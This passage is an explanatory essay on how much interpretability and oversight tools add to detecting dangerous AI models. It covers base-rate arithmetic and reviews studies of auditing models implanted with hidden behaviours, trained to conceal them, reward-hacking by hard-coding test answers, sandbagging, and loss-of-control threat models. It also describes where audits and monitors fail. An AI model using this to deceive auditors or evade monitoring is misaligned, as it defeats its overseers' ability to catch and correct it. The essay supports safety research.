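# How large an interpretability or oversight improvement must be to matter for safety

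## What detection tools do and what it means for an improvement to matter

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model's internal computations produce its outputs. Oversight is the broader practice of checking what a model does and correcting it. People do part of this checking themselves, and AI systems increasingly help them. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "scalable oversight" for arrangements in which AI systems oversee other AI systems. Researchers in both fields often report that a new tool helps reviewers find errors or concealed misbehaviour a few percentage points more often. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much such a gain improves safety. The percentage points alone do not settle that, because a ten-point gain can remove a large part of a danger or almost none of it.

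Developers need special tools to examine language models because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that someone wrote line by line. Training produces billions of numbers that together determine what the model does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares this process to growing a plant. He worries that developers can't tell from the numbers whether a model tends to deceive people. Asking the model helps only a little, since a deceptive model may lie. In the long run, he hopes for a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power before it goes into use.

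Interpretability researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that represents this activity as a small number of active concepts from a very large set. Researchers can then trace how one concept activates another. In Amodei's example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activates "Texas" before it produces "Austin". A tool that could identify, just as clearly, the step that leads a model to mislead its user would be a deception detector.

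### Auditing a model and monitoring its actions

Detection tools do two jobs. One is auditing, which means investigating a whole model for hidden or unintended behaviour, usually before release. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what an auditor might look for, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of deferring to users who are wrong. The auditor may be a person or an AI agent, and can choose from two families of tools.

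Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. An auditor can write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which sometimes draws out things the model would not have started to say on its own. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. White-box tools, such as sparse autoencoders and steering, read or change the model's internal states. In steering, the auditor adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal activity, such as one that separates honest replies from dishonest ones, and compares the result with the ordinary reply. Because auditors also have black-box tools, the usefulness of interpretability has to be judged against them.

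Monitoring means checking a model's individual actions or outputs while it is in use. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) mention classifiers that give a probability of harm, detectors that use the model's internal activations, and people who read generated content. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a monitor can read that too.

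*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives a reason to monitor any AI agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps with little instruction), even after an audit has cleared it. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and some failures will show up only while it runs. Shah and colleagues support monitoring because the model itself may be untrustworthy. They would first try to train a model that does what its developers intend, then plan for the possibility that they have failed by treating the model much as a security department treats an employee it does not trust. Interpretability supports both parts of this plan.

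An audit produces one verdict per model, while a monitor produces one for every action and often has to do so before the action takes effect. Even a dangerous model may take a million harmless actions for each harmful one. A claim that a tool "finds 60%" can therefore mean 60% of dangerous models or 60% of harmful actions, and readers can infer very little about one rate from the other.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

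For the arithmetic, each check either flags a case or does not, and each case is either dangerous or safe, so there are four possible outcomes. A dangerous case is a hit if flagged and a miss if not. A safe case is a false alarm if flagged and a correct clearance if not.

Four rates follow:

- The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer or tool flags.
- The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that go unflagged, so it equals one minus the hit rate.
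- The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that the reviewer or tool wrongly flags.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous before anyone runs a test.

In a hypothetical example, auditors examine 10,000 models, of which 5% are dangerous. A dangerous model here is one with a disposition that could lead to severe harm once it is in use, though it won't necessarily do so. The existing audit catches 50% of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe ones. A new tool raises the hit rate to 60% and leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged. Arrows mark the figures that the tool changes.

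| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous models** | 250 → 300 hits | 250 → 200 misses | 500 |
| **Safe models** | 950 false alarms | 8,550 correct clearances | 9,500 |
| **Total** | 1,200 → 1,250 | 8,800 → 8,750 | 10,000 |

All that has happened is that 50 models have moved from the "miss" cell to the "hit" cell. One can call this a gain of ten percentage points in the hit rate, or a fall of one fifth in the misses. If the new audit still catches everything the old one caught, and raises its false alarms on the same safe models, one can also call it a different verdict in one audit out of 200. Each description is correct, and they leave very different impressions. (Overall accuracy would be a worse summary still, since an audit that never flagged anything would be right about 95% of these models.)

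The assumption about false alarms is generous. Auditors can nearly always catch more dangerous models by flagging more readily, but then they also flag more safe ones. In the example, someone already has to investigate 950 false alarms to find 250 real problems.

A real developer would struggle to fill in this table reliably. Researchers estimate hit rates on test models, which they have deliberately given a known hidden behaviour, and false-alarm rates on models they have good reason to think are safe. We don't yet know whether those figures carry over to models that nobody has tampered with. The base rate is even harder to estimate, because counting the dangerous models would require already knowing which ones they are, and that is what an audit is meant to find out. The 5% in the example was chosen to make the arithmetic easy and is not based on evidence.

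### The catastrophe in question

Shah and colleagues are concerned with severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". *California SB 53* (2025) sets a lower and more exact threshold. In AGORA's copy, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

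The most extreme outcome is what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. This would require a system that is capable enough to undermine human control, has a propensity to use its capabilities that way, and has been deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Audits like those described above are mainly used to detect the propensity, and monitoring is used to detect the acts that follow from it. Experts disagree widely about how plausible loss of control is. Some consider even human extinction plausible, while others reject such outcomes because they expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The second reason holds only if the detection tools are good enough.

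A billion-dollar incident and an irreversible loss of control have very different probabilities, so any estimate has to state which of them it concerns. Nobody can calculate the probability of the larger harms from past frequencies. An insurer can look up how often drivers of a certain age crash, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction through AI has no comparable set of past events. Researchers can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts from some physics and thousands of recorded small impacts, but there is no similar theory for extinction through AI. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong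 records on other questions was 0.38%.

We also can't tell from those records which forecasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one would score higher. They object to using such numbers in public policy, but not to forecasting as research or as an aid to private decisions. Their objection is also weaker against comparisons than against absolute figures. In the example, the misses fall by a fifth whether 5% of the models are dangerous or 0.05%.

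Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace engineers' usual method for assessing rare disasters to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors. The analysts broke a catastrophic accident down into smaller failures, assigned each a probability, and combined the probabilities. This works if analysts can list the possible failures beforehand. Jackson and colleagues think it fits AI poorly, because a general-purpose system in an open-ended setting can fail in ways nobody has listed, and its outputs may hide the error. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that testers cannot feasibly reproduce conditions close to real use, and that the steps of a disaster scenario depend on one another in ways that are hard to model.

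Running many trials does little to establish that disasters are rare enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than one deployment in 10,000 ends in disaster, a developer would need about 30,000 independent deployments under realistic conditions without a single disaster, and for the harms at issue even one failed trial is too many. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers must prepare their safeguards before clear evidence of the danger exists. An estimate of what a safeguard contributes then has to combine measurements, such as a hit rate on test models, with judgment.

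### Three senses in which an improvement can matter

**An improvement can lower expected risk.** Expected risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the harms that might occur. Suppose a developer releases every model its audit clears and holds back every model it flags, and a new tool reduces the number of dangerous models it releases from 250 to 200. If each of these models carries the same chance of catastrophe, the risk from released models falls by a fifth. All of that reduction comes from the 50 models the developer now holds back, so even a very good tool would not reduce risk if the developer ignored its flags.

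**It can change a decision.** Someone deciding whether to release a particular model cares less about the average over 10,000 models than about whether the new tool could change a "yes" to a "no". Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively in-house. A better audit is of no use to that decision if none of its possible findings would change it. A better tool can also lead to a release, because a developer that has held a model back for lack of evidence may release it after a clean result. The public then faces some risk from the model where it faced none before, along with whatever benefits the model brings.

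**An improvement can support a claim of safety that nobody could make before.** Shah and colleagues separate the measures that reduce a risk from the work of showing that the reduction is enough, which includes stress tests by people who try to defeat the measures. That work usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A safety case sets out the main claim, the smaller claims it depends on, and the evidence for each. A new tool that finds no fault in a model can still supply missing evidence, though how much credit it deserves depends on how well its developers can show that it works on similar models.

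An improvement can matter in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose the developer in the example wants to claim that fewer than 1% of the models it releases are dangerous. With the old audit, 250 of the 8,800 cleared models are dangerous, or about 2.8%. With the new tool, 200 of 8,750 are, or about 2.3%. Releasing 50 fewer dangerous models reduces expected risk, but the developer still cannot make its claim. To do so at the same false-alarm rate, it would need a tool with a hit rate of about 83%.

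## How much AI assistance and interpretability tools add to a reviewer

In the invented example, a new tool takes an audit from catching 50% of dangerous models to catching 60%. Those ten percentage points are the tool's uplift, meaning how much better a reviewer does with the tool than without it. A tool's uplift and its accuracy when used alone are poor guides to each other. A detector that is right 90% of the time adds nothing if the reviewer ignores it, or if it finds only what the reviewer would have found anyway. A much less accurate detector could add a lot if it catches cases the reviewer misses.

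To measure uplift, meaning how much a tool helps a reviewer, researchers have to score the reviewer on comparable cases with and without the tool. If they also score the tool alone, they can see whether adding the reviewer makes the results better or worse. If a paper reports only the tool's own score, readers can't tell how much the tool helps a reviewer, even if that score is high.

### People who get help from an AI

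Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took all three measurements at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to judge whether sentences from a Gemini model's answers were accurate, using 1,918 sentences that higher-quality raters had labelled. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim in the sentence and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online judged 75.1% correctly as individuals and 80.6% by majority vote.

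Despite these averages, people could still improve on the AI's results, because its confidence was a fairly good guide to its mistakes. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI scored only 60.5%, against 71.3% for the people's majority vote. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When raters saw the AI's search results and chosen quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, their majority vote on the 280 sentences reached 84.5%, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Only about 15% of the sentences went to people, so a 13-point gain on those sentences raised overall accuracy by two points.

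The 13 points probably overstate what the quotations contributed, because the 71.3% comes from the first wave of raters and the 84.5% from a later wave open to people who had already practised the task. A fairer comparison comes from ten groups that worked in the same period and had no members in common. On the difficult sentences, individual raters scored 69.3% without help and 73.3% with search results and quotations. That four-point gain is statistically significant (p = 0.023), but the study tested nine kinds of help, and at least one result that strong would appear by chance nearly one time in five even if none of them worked.

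None of the other eight kinds of assistance produced a significant gain. Several of them included the AI's verdict, and raters relied on it too much. When the verdict was right, raters who saw it along with the reasoning scored up to 86%, against 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled. Raters who saw only search results and quotations scored eight points higher than unaided raters when the AI had reached the right verdict, and no worse when it hadn't.

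*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports a similar effect among participants who had to identify the legal provision that a piece of online content violated. Some used an "evaluative" assistant, which presents evidence for and against the options instead of recommending one. When the AI was wrong, these participants chose the correct provision 28 percentage points more often than those who got conventional AI explanations.

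The uplift in the fact-checking study disappeared with practice. By the last wave, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than unaided raters (p = 0.004). Uplift therefore depends on who uses the tool, and a tool that helps beginners may not help a developer's experienced auditors.

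People can also trust a tool too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people short accounts of events such as car accidents, some truthful and some containing lies. Each account came with a judgement presented as coming from a lie-detecting AI. The AI was fictitious, so the researchers could set its accuracy at 89% for one group of participants and 54% for the other. They scored the AI and the people by AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random dangerous case (here, a lie) above a random safe one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

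The accurate AI had an AUROC of 0.90, and the people who saw its judgements reached 0.76. (Neither number is a percentage of right answers.) By overriding the AI, they lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. They mostly overrode accusations. On a 100-point scale, they moved the accurate AI's judgement about 17 points towards honesty when it called an account a lie, but less than 3 points towards deception when it called an account true. They also moved further from confident accusations than from hesitant ones. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overrating their own skill, and suggest that the social consequences of calling someone a liar also play a part. An auditor who has to tell colleagues that their new model is deceptive may be similarly reluctant.

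The uplift in that study was nevertheless probably large. The study had no group without an AI, but earlier research found that untrained people detect lies about as well as chance, and participants with the inaccurate AI scored 0.57. The uplift was therefore probably from somewhere near that to 0.76, though participants would have scored higher by copying the AI's answers.

### Debate between AI systems

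Those experiments mostly involved an AI that gave mistaken advice without trying to mislead. Safety researchers also worry about reviewers who must judge a model that knows more than they do and may be arguing for a false answer. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks one. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

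*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. Participants chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a comparison condition, a single copy of the model argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one, and took questions from the participant. Accuracy in that condition did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

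The gain from debate is less solid than it looks, because the participants started below 50%. If the debate had only left them guessing at random, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, a rise that accounts for more than half of the observed gain. They gave 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. The group that heard a single expert began at 51.3%, so random guessing would not have raised its accuracy. The pooled answers are better evidence for debate. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers, giving confident answers more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which would be hard to reach by guessing.

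They also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. In this version, participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, but the result does not differ significantly from chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests, 95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). The argument for transfer is that people scored about as well on the related question as others did on the debated question. But the uncertainty on that difference is around 14 points either way, so the two scores could easily be far apart, and the experiment leaves open whether the benefit transfers.

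With AI models as judges, the results were mixed. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for this kind of variation. In their experiments one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model criticises or endorses it, and a weaker model judges whether it is right. Compared with hearing from the proposer alone, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong solutions.)

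The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish this as a rule. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that later rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

Their results also separate the two kinds of error. In the three successful combinations, the judges' miss rate (the share of wrong solutions they accepted) fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while they rejected right solutions about as often as before. The invented example assumes this pattern, but few of the human studies report enough data to check for it.

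An overall accuracy figure can hide a lot of this sort of variation. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers people who check requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant fails to respond. With an AI assistant, reviewers worked faster and were 5.3 points more accurate on average. But for requests with one category of major error, the share they correctly rejected rose by 33 points. If those errors did the most damage, the average would badly understate the assistant's value.

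### Auditors with black-box and white-box tools

Auditing a whole model is harder to study than fact-checking, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, with sparse autoencoders among their tools. In another game that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests. These games showed that auditors can sometimes find a concealed objective, but the first game's four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often they succeed, and nobody can play again after learning the answer.

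Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to get around this by using an AI agent as the auditor. They implanted 14 different hidden behaviours in versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, using two methods for each behaviour. One method trained the model on chat transcripts in which an assistant displays the behaviour, and the other trained it on fictional documents that describe the model as having the behaviour.

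The resulting models often confessed when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The milder one, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on examples of answers that don't confess. The other, KTO, also penalises confessions and produced models that confessed less. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways to implant them and two ways to conceal them gives 56 test models.

The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each condition, it can chat with the model under investigation and use one extra tool. It ends each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counts as a success if any guess is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

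This success rate is generous, because a list of ten possible problems, nine of them imaginary, would not settle much in a real audit. Every model in AuditBench also has a hidden behaviour, so the experiment can't measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, averaged over very different tasks. Some behaviours were barely hidden, and the agent noticed in 60 of 64 runs that a model cared unusually strongly about animal welfare. The best tool, a black-box tool for text completion, raised the overall rate to 58.0%. A helper model writes varied opening texts, has the model continue each one without the usual chat formatting, and passes the results to the agent. Two other black-box tools also use a helper model. The one that starts the model's reply reached 51.6%, and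 the one that has the model write the user's next message reached 53.2%.

Without the helper, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, slightly below chat alone. So nearly all of the uplift came from having something that used the technique well, and testing the techniques alone would have made them look worthless.

White-box tools added much less, and how much depended on the way the test models had come about:

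| How the model acquired its behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Five white-box tools, on average | Text completion with a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional documents | Supervised | 46.9%, up from 40.2% with chat alone | 86.6% |
| Chat transcripts | Supervised | Within a point of chat alone | Modest gain |
| Fictional documents | KTO | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Chat transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points below chat alone | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

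On the easiest models, text completion had an uplift of 46 points. On the hardest, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve made the agent worse. Text completion may have worked partly because it matched the training, since a model that learned its behaviour from documents is likely to reveal it when it writes documents. A developer could not tell from the headline gain of 22.5 points alone whether its own model was more like the easiest models or the hardest.

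The averages somewhat understate how much the better white-box tools help. One of the five, steering towards honesty, lowered success everywhere, to 22.3% overall. The other four averaged about 51% on the easiest models, an uplift of 11 points. The strongest were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and steering with a pattern derived from confessions. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average but sometimes helped a lot. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, and 15 of 16 with text completion and a helper.

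### Why an informative tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools did well in separate tests of whether their output contained relevant evidence but still failed to help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

**Agents underuse the tools or use them badly.** When the agent had the plain text-completion tool, it did not use it at all in two thirds of runs. When it could write the opening words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway, which revealed nothing new. The helper models fixed this by doing the work automatically.

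**Misleading tool output can displace better work.** In one condition, agents could read summaries of conversations produced by Petri, an automated testing program. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and overall success fell to 30.9%. They were much better at spotting deference to users who are wrong, which they found in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they were worse at spotting a fondness for animals, which they found in only 37 of 64. Steering the model towards honesty also misled agents, because it often produced confessions to faults the model did not have, which the agents then investigated.

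**Agents can have strong evidence of a behaviour and still fail to identify it.** One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers to the tests. Sparse autoencoders picked up activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, though it's much easier to see how it fits once you know the answer. The agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

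All three problems might shrink as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 is a weak auditor by late-2026 standards, and a better one could write its own varied prompts or ignore a bad lead. But a better agent would presumably also find more with chat alone, as the practised fact-checkers did without the AI's quotations, so the tools could add either more or less than they do for Haiku 4.5.

### Behaviour that nobody implanted

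*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., August 2026) tested white-box tools on behaviour that nobody had deliberately put into the models. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, and picks out surprising responses. An AI agent then edits the prompt in various ways to find out what caused each response.

In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would return in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had two parameters named "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the maximum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had been causing the mistake.

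Experiments like this give the researchers questions with known answers. The researchers show another AI agent the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. They then ask the agent how likely the claim is to be true. In some conditions the agent can also consult a white-box tool up to five times. The three tools are sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, which produce a written description of a model's internal activity. All three helped in earlier auditing work.

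None of the tools improved on reading the conversation. This held for two models under study and for agents built on models from three companies. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool did not change this result.

The tools' output changed the agents' answers. It sometimes improved them, but it also misled the agents or left out what mattered, and these effects cancelled out. The descriptions of internal activity nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected the two. Among the claims that were true, a judge model found an explicit statement of the cause in 0.6% of cases.

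Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with earlier successes. Implanting a behaviour through narrow training tends to leave something out of place in the model's internal activity. In one standard test, a model has learned to keep a word secret, and an auditor can often find the word by looking for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. Gemma's mistake about the code involved nothing out of place. Its cause was visible in the prompt but hard to recognise as the cause.

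How much this matters for safety depends on which of the two cases a dangerous model would resemble. If a model carried a secret aim into unrelated conversations, an auditor might find it the same way as the secret word. If it misbehaved only in certain situations, such as when it saw signs that nobody was watching, it would be more like the cases in CHIVE. The study can't show how well auditors would do against such a model, because few of its surprising behaviours involve a concealed aim. A real auditor could also steer the model and edit prompts, which the study's agents were not allowed to do because it would have come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict.

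Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This is some evidence against the claim, sometimes made by supporters of these tools, that their real use is to suggest hypotheses that an auditor can then check by other means. It is not conclusive, because the sample is small and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers.

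*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, also concludes that current tools of this kind do not clearly help investigating agents. It cites Karvonen and colleagues for this, so it does not add independent evidence.

The tools are still improving. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave such a tool access to more of the model's internal activity and trained it to make fewer false statements. The new version did better on most of their tests, but it was no better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is the test closest to the questions in CHIVE. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the internal activity may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

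These tests mostly measure the tool rather than a reviewer using it, but one comparison hints at how much the tool adds. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to work out facts about the writers of various texts, such as their native language. Qwen did better with the tool's descriptions of Qwen's internal activity than with the texts. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better than Qwen from the texts alone, which left the tool with less to add. A developer that audits its models with the strongest agents available should also expect the tool to add less.

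### Whether test models resemble real ones

Almost every auditing result above comes from test models with implanted behaviours. The results carry over to real models only if those behaviours are about as easy to find as ones learned in ordinary training.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried four white-box tools on 61 small test models. They gave each model one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and used seven training methods for each quirk. A quirk would be easier to find in a model that showed it more often, so they adjusted the training until nearly all models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

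The tools' success still varied widely from one training method to another, and no method was easiest across all quirks and tools. Most researchers add a quirk after the rest of the training is over. When Szablewski and colleagues instead added it during one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a real disposition would arise, it was often harder to find. It was usually much harder to find when a fresh model learned it from another model's answers. Both findings suggest that results from ordinary test models overstate how well white-box tools work, although the models in this study had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless.

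Test models can also make a tool look less useful than it would be on a normal model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that the training often damages a test model, so that it converses badly or repeats itself. They re-examined 19 models from the Lottery collection with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words. The tool revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A healthy model may therefore be easier to read than a damaged one, at least with this tool.

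Wang and colleagues then trained 163 medical test models, each with a bias related to a patient's race, sex or age. All three of their white-box tools helped an auditing agent find the racial bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. Models that had kept more of their original abilities revealed more about a racial bias but less about a gender bias. These results give no basis for correcting for unrealistic test models by subtracting a fixed amount from every published uplift. They don't establish how large the correction should be, or even that it should lower the uplift.

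Some of AuditBench's own models repeat their training material without prompting, according to *your model organisms might be fried*, a research note from Arcadia Alignment. Without their usual instructions, the Qwen versions trained on fictional documents mentioned the invented model or company from those documents in 15.2% of 18,584 responses. In a sample of 300 such responses, 41% were unrelated to what the user had asked, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as established fact. An AuditBench researcher replied that the benchmark's main results come from the Llama versions, and another commenter thought "fried" was too strong a word for most of the evidence.

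The same discussion includes the highest uplift reported on AuditBench. A small group of independent researchers built a tool that has a test model complete many fragments of text, then ranks the completions by how much more likely they are under the test model than under a trusted one. The top-ranked completions often reveal the implanted behaviour, sometimes in the exact words of the training data. The researchers report that an auditor using this tool has an average detection rate of 0.73 on AuditBench, and a rate close to the maximum on models trained on documents.

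The group does not present this as good news for auditing, because the tool works by exploiting the tendency of a narrowly trained model to repeat what it was trained on. The group expects a model that became deceptive in some other way not to do this. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models with many different kinds of training, since nobody knows which kind produces models most like those that will need auditing.

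## From accuracy to missed dangers

Papers on detection tools often report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. In the invented example, the old audit gives the right verdict on 8,800 of the 10,000 models (250 hits and 8,550 correct clearances). The new tool gets 8,850 right, which raises accuracy from 88.0% to 88.5%. This small gain in accuracy reduces the number of dangerous models missed by one fifth, from 250 to 200.

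Both figures are still below the 95% accuracy of an audit that never flags anything. The half-point gain can also come entirely from fewer false alarms. Suppose a rival tool catches no additional dangerous models but cuts false alarms from 950 to 900. Accuracy again rises from 88.0% to 88.5%. Avoiding 50 needless investigations is useful, but the developer still misses 250 dangerous models, so it releases as many as before. A reader who sees only the accuracy figures can't tell the two tools apart.

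### Where the base rate matters

Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then:

accuracy = b × h + (1 − b) × (1 − f)

In the example, 5% of models are dangerous, so a perfect hit rate contributes only five points to accuracy, and raising the hit rate by ten points adds half a point. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same gain would add a hundredth of a point. Cutting the false-alarm rate by one point adds nearly a full point in either case. A team that tunes its tool for accuracy will therefore mostly be tuning it to avoid flagging safe models.

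The relative fall in misses is much closer to what a safety decision needs:

fall in misses = (new h − old h) / (1 − old h)

In the example, the better audit removes 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%, of the misses, whatever the base rate. But the share depends on the old audit's catch rate. Ten extra points remove about 11% of the misses if the old audit caught 10% of dangerous models, and two thirds if it caught 85%. The same calculation works for errors in general. The fact-checking gain from 87.7% to 91.3% accuracy cut errors by 29%. But some of those errors may have been accurate sentences that the system marked as wrong, so misses may not have fallen by 29%.

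Someone who has to act on a flag needs a different number, the chance that the flagged case really is dangerous:

chance that a flagged case is dangerous = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are hits, and the denominator is that share plus the share that are false alarms. The base rate affects the result more than anything else here. The table uses the example's false-alarm rate of 10% throughout.

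| Base rate | Chance that a flag is right, old audit | Chance that a flag is right, new audit | False alarms per hit, new audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.8% | 24.0% | About 3 |
| 0.1% | 0.50% | 0.60% | About 170 |
| One in a million | 0.0005% | 0.0006% | About 170,000 |

A flag multiplies the odds that a case is dangerous by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate (h / f), which is 5 for the old audit and 6 for the new one. Multiplying the odds by 6 raises a 5% chance of danger to 24%, but raises a one-in-a-million chance to only about six in a million. Higher hit rates can't fix this, because h can at most double from 50%, whereas f can fall a thousandfold or more. For half of all flags to be right at a base rate of one in a million, a tool with a 60% hit rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.6 in a million. A base rate that low would be strange in an audit for dangerous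 models, but it is realistic for a monitor that looks for harmful actions.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, do a similar calculation for impersonation in video and voice calls. They imagine a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate calls. If one call in a hundred is an attack, 47.6% of the interruptions are justified. At one in a thousand the figure is 8.3%, and at one in ten thousand it is 0.9%. Interrupting only 0.1% of legitimate calls would raise the one-in-a-thousand figure to 47.4%. They also suggest running the checks only at high-stakes moments, such as before a large money transfer, because attacks should make up a larger share of the cases checked. A developer could do the same by monitoring only the actions that could cause serious harm.

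### AUROC and the operating point

Most detectors give each case a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. Lowering this threshold produces more hits and more false alarms. The chosen setting is the operating point, and it fixes h and f together. Since one detector has many possible operating points, researchers like to summarise all of them with AUROC. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as a formula that counts ties as half:

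AUROC = P(a random dangerous case scores above a random safe one) + ½ × P(the two scores tie)

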